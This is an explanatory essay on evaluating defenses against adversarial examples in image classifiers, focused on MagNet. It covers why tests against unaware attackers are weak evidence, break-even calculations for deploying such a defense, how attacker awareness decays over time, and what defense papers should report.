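Passing a test against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues express this as an informal theorem that, for any attack, one can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, the C&W attack leaves traces on the borders of MNIST digit images. A filter that rejects every image with a positive border pixel would catch many C&W images and would do well in a test that used only that attack. The filter would have no effect on an attacker who left the border unchanged.

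Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Full-knowledge attacks got past all ten, but only six did much worse than people had believed against an unaware attacker. So roughly four in ten defenses that were not robust passed the weaker test. Suppose that one new defense in ten is robust, and that robust defenses always pass. Of 100 new defenses, the 10 robust ones pass and so do 36 of the other 90. A defense that passes therefore has a 10/46, or 22 per cent, chance of being robust, up from 10 per cent before the test. The "one in ten" is a guess and ten detectors are a small sample, but any similar numbers lead to the same conclusion, that passing makes a defense a little more likely to be robust and failing rules it out.

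### How much weight researchers give such tests

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called defending against attacks that ignore the defense "necessary but not sufficient" and considered evaluations that use only such attacks to be of very limited use. They reasoned that researchers developed the published attacks, and chose their default settings, with earlier defenses in mind, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly on a new defense for reasons unrelated to security.

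They apply this to all research on robustness, including work by people who do not expect an attacker. Some researchers study adversarial examples to learn how a system, perhaps one in a car, behaves in the worst case. Random testing is a poor way to find out, because if a system fails once in a billion times, a million trials have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure. Images made to fool the undefended classifier are much better chosen than random ones, but they have a similar weakness, because nobody chose them to test the defended system.

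Tramèr and colleagues (2020) were a little more accepting of these sanity checks. They would confine them to an appendix, but thought it important to include them to show that simple methods do not break the defense. They gave strong generic attacks, such as AutoAttack, no higher status. AutoAttack's inventors had run it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It only partly succeeded against two of these, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with their own attacks. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defenses that reject images.

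Lu and colleagues (2018) treated attacks that transfer from the undefended classifier to the defended one as the baseline test of a defense. They added that such attacks are practical, since anyone with a similar network can prepare them without knowing anything about the target. This sounds more favourable to the test than the other two positions, but Lu and colleagues used it to break MagNet. Failing the test is conclusive evidence against a defense, whatever passing it may show.

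The test also helps catch mistakes in stronger tests, as a transfer attack did with thermometer encoding. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look for individual images where the weaker attack works and the stronger one does not, and to find out why. Suppose a full-knowledge attack fools a system on 50 of 100 images, and an unaware attack fools it on 30, including 10 that the first attack missed. Accuracy against a full-knowledge attacker is then at most 40 per cent, because that attacker could also have used the unaware attack. The 10 images also suggest that the full-knowledge attack is searching badly and that the true accuracy may be much lower.

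### When such a defense would still pay

A defense that works only against unaware attackers might still be worth installing if most attackers don't know about it. MagNet's CIFAR-10 results illustrate this if every error counts equally, whether or not an attacker caused it. According to Meng and Chen, MagNet raised accuracy on C&W images from 0 to 93.7 per cent and lowered it on normal images from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent.

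Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, and $u$ the share of those attacks that come from unaware attackers. Let $G$ be the gain on their images, here 93.7 points, and $L$ the loss on normal images, here 3.8 points. Assume that MagNet does nothing against the other attackers. Installing it then changes the accuracy over all inputs by

$$p\,u\,G - (1-p)\,L$$

This is zero when

$$p^* = \frac{L}{uG + L}$$

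If every attacker is unaware, $p^*$ is 3.8/(93.7 + 3.8), or 3.9 per cent, so MagNet does more good than harm only if more than about one input in 26 is an attack. If half of the attacks come from unaware attackers, $p^*$ rises to 3.8/(46.85 + 3.8), or 7.5 per cent.

These shares are high for most uses of a classifier. If a service labels a million pictures a day and 1 per cent of them are C&W images from unaware attackers, MagNet would prevent about 9,400 errors on the 10,000 attacked pictures and cause about 37,600 new ones on the 990,000 normal pictures.

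The C&W attack with the L2 measure is also the most favourable case in Meng and Chen's table, because the classifier got none of the images right without MagNet and nearly all of them right with it. The table's smallest gain, 53.9 points against the weaker of the two fast gradient attacks, gives a break-even share of 6.6 per cent even if no attacker knows about the defense.

A second calculation uses the copy of MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained. It lowered accuracy on normal images from 86.9 to 83.3 per cent, and at the worst settings it stopped 48 per cent of C&W images and 20 per cent of EAD images. The table gives the percentage of inputs that must be attacks for the defense's gains on attacked images to offset its losses on normal ones, assuming the undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

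| Share of attacks that come from unaware attackers | Meng and Chen's MagNet, C&W | Lu and colleagues' copy, C&W | Lu and colleagues' copy, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 26.2 |
| 25 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 42.7 | 63.9 |

Which attack the unaware attackers use matters about as much here as the share of attackers who are unaware. If they all use EAD, the copy needs about twice as many attacks to break even as it does if they all use C&W.

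Treating all errors as equally harmful is a strong assumption. Carlini and colleagues note that an error on an attacker's input can matter more or less than one on a random input, depending on what the system is for. They think any loss of accuracy on normal inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are very rare and do little harm. The formula can account for this if $G$ is multiplied by the number of ordinary errors that are as bad as one successful attack. If that number is 100 and all attackers are unaware, Meng and Chen's MagNet breaks even when about one input in 2,500 is an attack. An operator who fears a few very harmful attacks would therefore have a reason to install MagNet, but the people behind such attacks also have the most to gain from finding out about it.

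### How long attackers stay unaware

The share $u$ is unlikely to stay the same after the defense is installed. Attackers learn about a defense when their images fail, when someone publishes a description of it, or when they download a tool that somebody else has adapted to it. Designers start this process themselves if they publish a paper about the defense, but if they keep it secret, nobody outside can check their figures. Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries.

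Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share of unaware attackers at which the defense still pays:

$$u^* = \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G}$$

If 5 per cent of inputs are attacks, Meng and Chen's MagNet is worth using only if $u$, the share of attackers unaware of it, is at least 77 per cent. Suppose that all attackers start out unaware, and that each month a fifth of those still unaware learn about MagNet. The share falls to 80 per cent after one month and 64 per cent after two, so MagNet stops being worth using during the second month. If 10 per cent of inputs are attacks, the required share is about 36 per cent, and MagNet stays worth using into the fifth month.

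The formula counts images rather than attackers, and attackers who succeed have more reason to send images. If 90 unaware attackers send one image each and 10 informed attackers send ten each, 90 per cent of the attackers are unaware, but they send only 47 per cent of the images.

Some things slow the decline. Many attackers probably never read papers on adversarial examples, and the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined suggest that old tricks stay in use for decades. Others will move on to another target after a few failures, which lowers $p$ as well as $u$. Any value of $u$ is a guess, so a designer who relies on unaware attackers should state the value they assume and how long they expect it to hold.

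### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a result against an unaware attacker only if they know that the attacker was unaware. Researchers have called this test "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box", so a paper should say plainly that the attacker computed the images without knowing about the defense. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, such as 90 per cent accuracy against an attacker who has full access and changes no pixel by more than 0.031. A similar claim for MagNet might be that it rejects or correctly labels 93.7 per cent of untargeted C&W images on CIFAR-10 when the attacker made them for the undefended classifier and did not know about MagNet. Readers would also need the confidence setting and the mean distortion, but Meng and Chen give neither for the C&W attacks in their main table.

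This figure should be reported next to the accuracy against the strongest adaptive attack, measured on the same images and with the same limit. The difference between the two shows how much of the protection depends on attackers not knowing about the defense. For mixup inference, almost all of the protection depended on this.

Designers can also make the unaware attacker as strong as possible. Meng and Chen's ten attacks came from only four methods, and Carlini and colleagues see little use in running many nearly identical attacks. They suggest starting with EAD for L1 distance, C&W for L2 and PGD for L-infinity. For transfer attacks, they recommend images that the source model mislabels with high confidence, images that fool several source models at once, and adversarially trained source models. An unaware attacker may use all of these, because none requires knowledge of the defense. The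 designers' paper should then count an image as safe only if it withstood every attack, and list the settings of each.

For a defense that rejects inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting a curve of accuracy on normal images against the detector's threshold. Meng and Chen chose one threshold for each detector, so a reader can work out the break-even share only for that choice. With the curve, someone who expects one attack in a thousand inputs could check whether any threshold suits them. The curve should include noisy images that have not been attacked, since rejecting these is harmless in some uses but unacceptable in others.

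Comparisons with rival defenses need current figures. If a defense's reported accuracy was 99 per cent and a later attack reduced it to 80, Carlini and colleagues say new papers should quote the lower figure. A designer has not shown that his defense is better if he compares its accuracy against an unaware attacker with a rival's result that has since been broken, or with a rival's accuracy under a stronger attack.

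Finally, other researchers need the code and the trained models to check a defense, as the unsettled CIFAR-10 figures for MagNet show. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they examined as testing them. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a short command that runs the complete defense on a single image, because designers tend to write code that processes large batches quickly and is hard for a stranger to check. They estimated in 2019 that researchers published one paper re-evaluating existing defenses for every ten proposing new ones.
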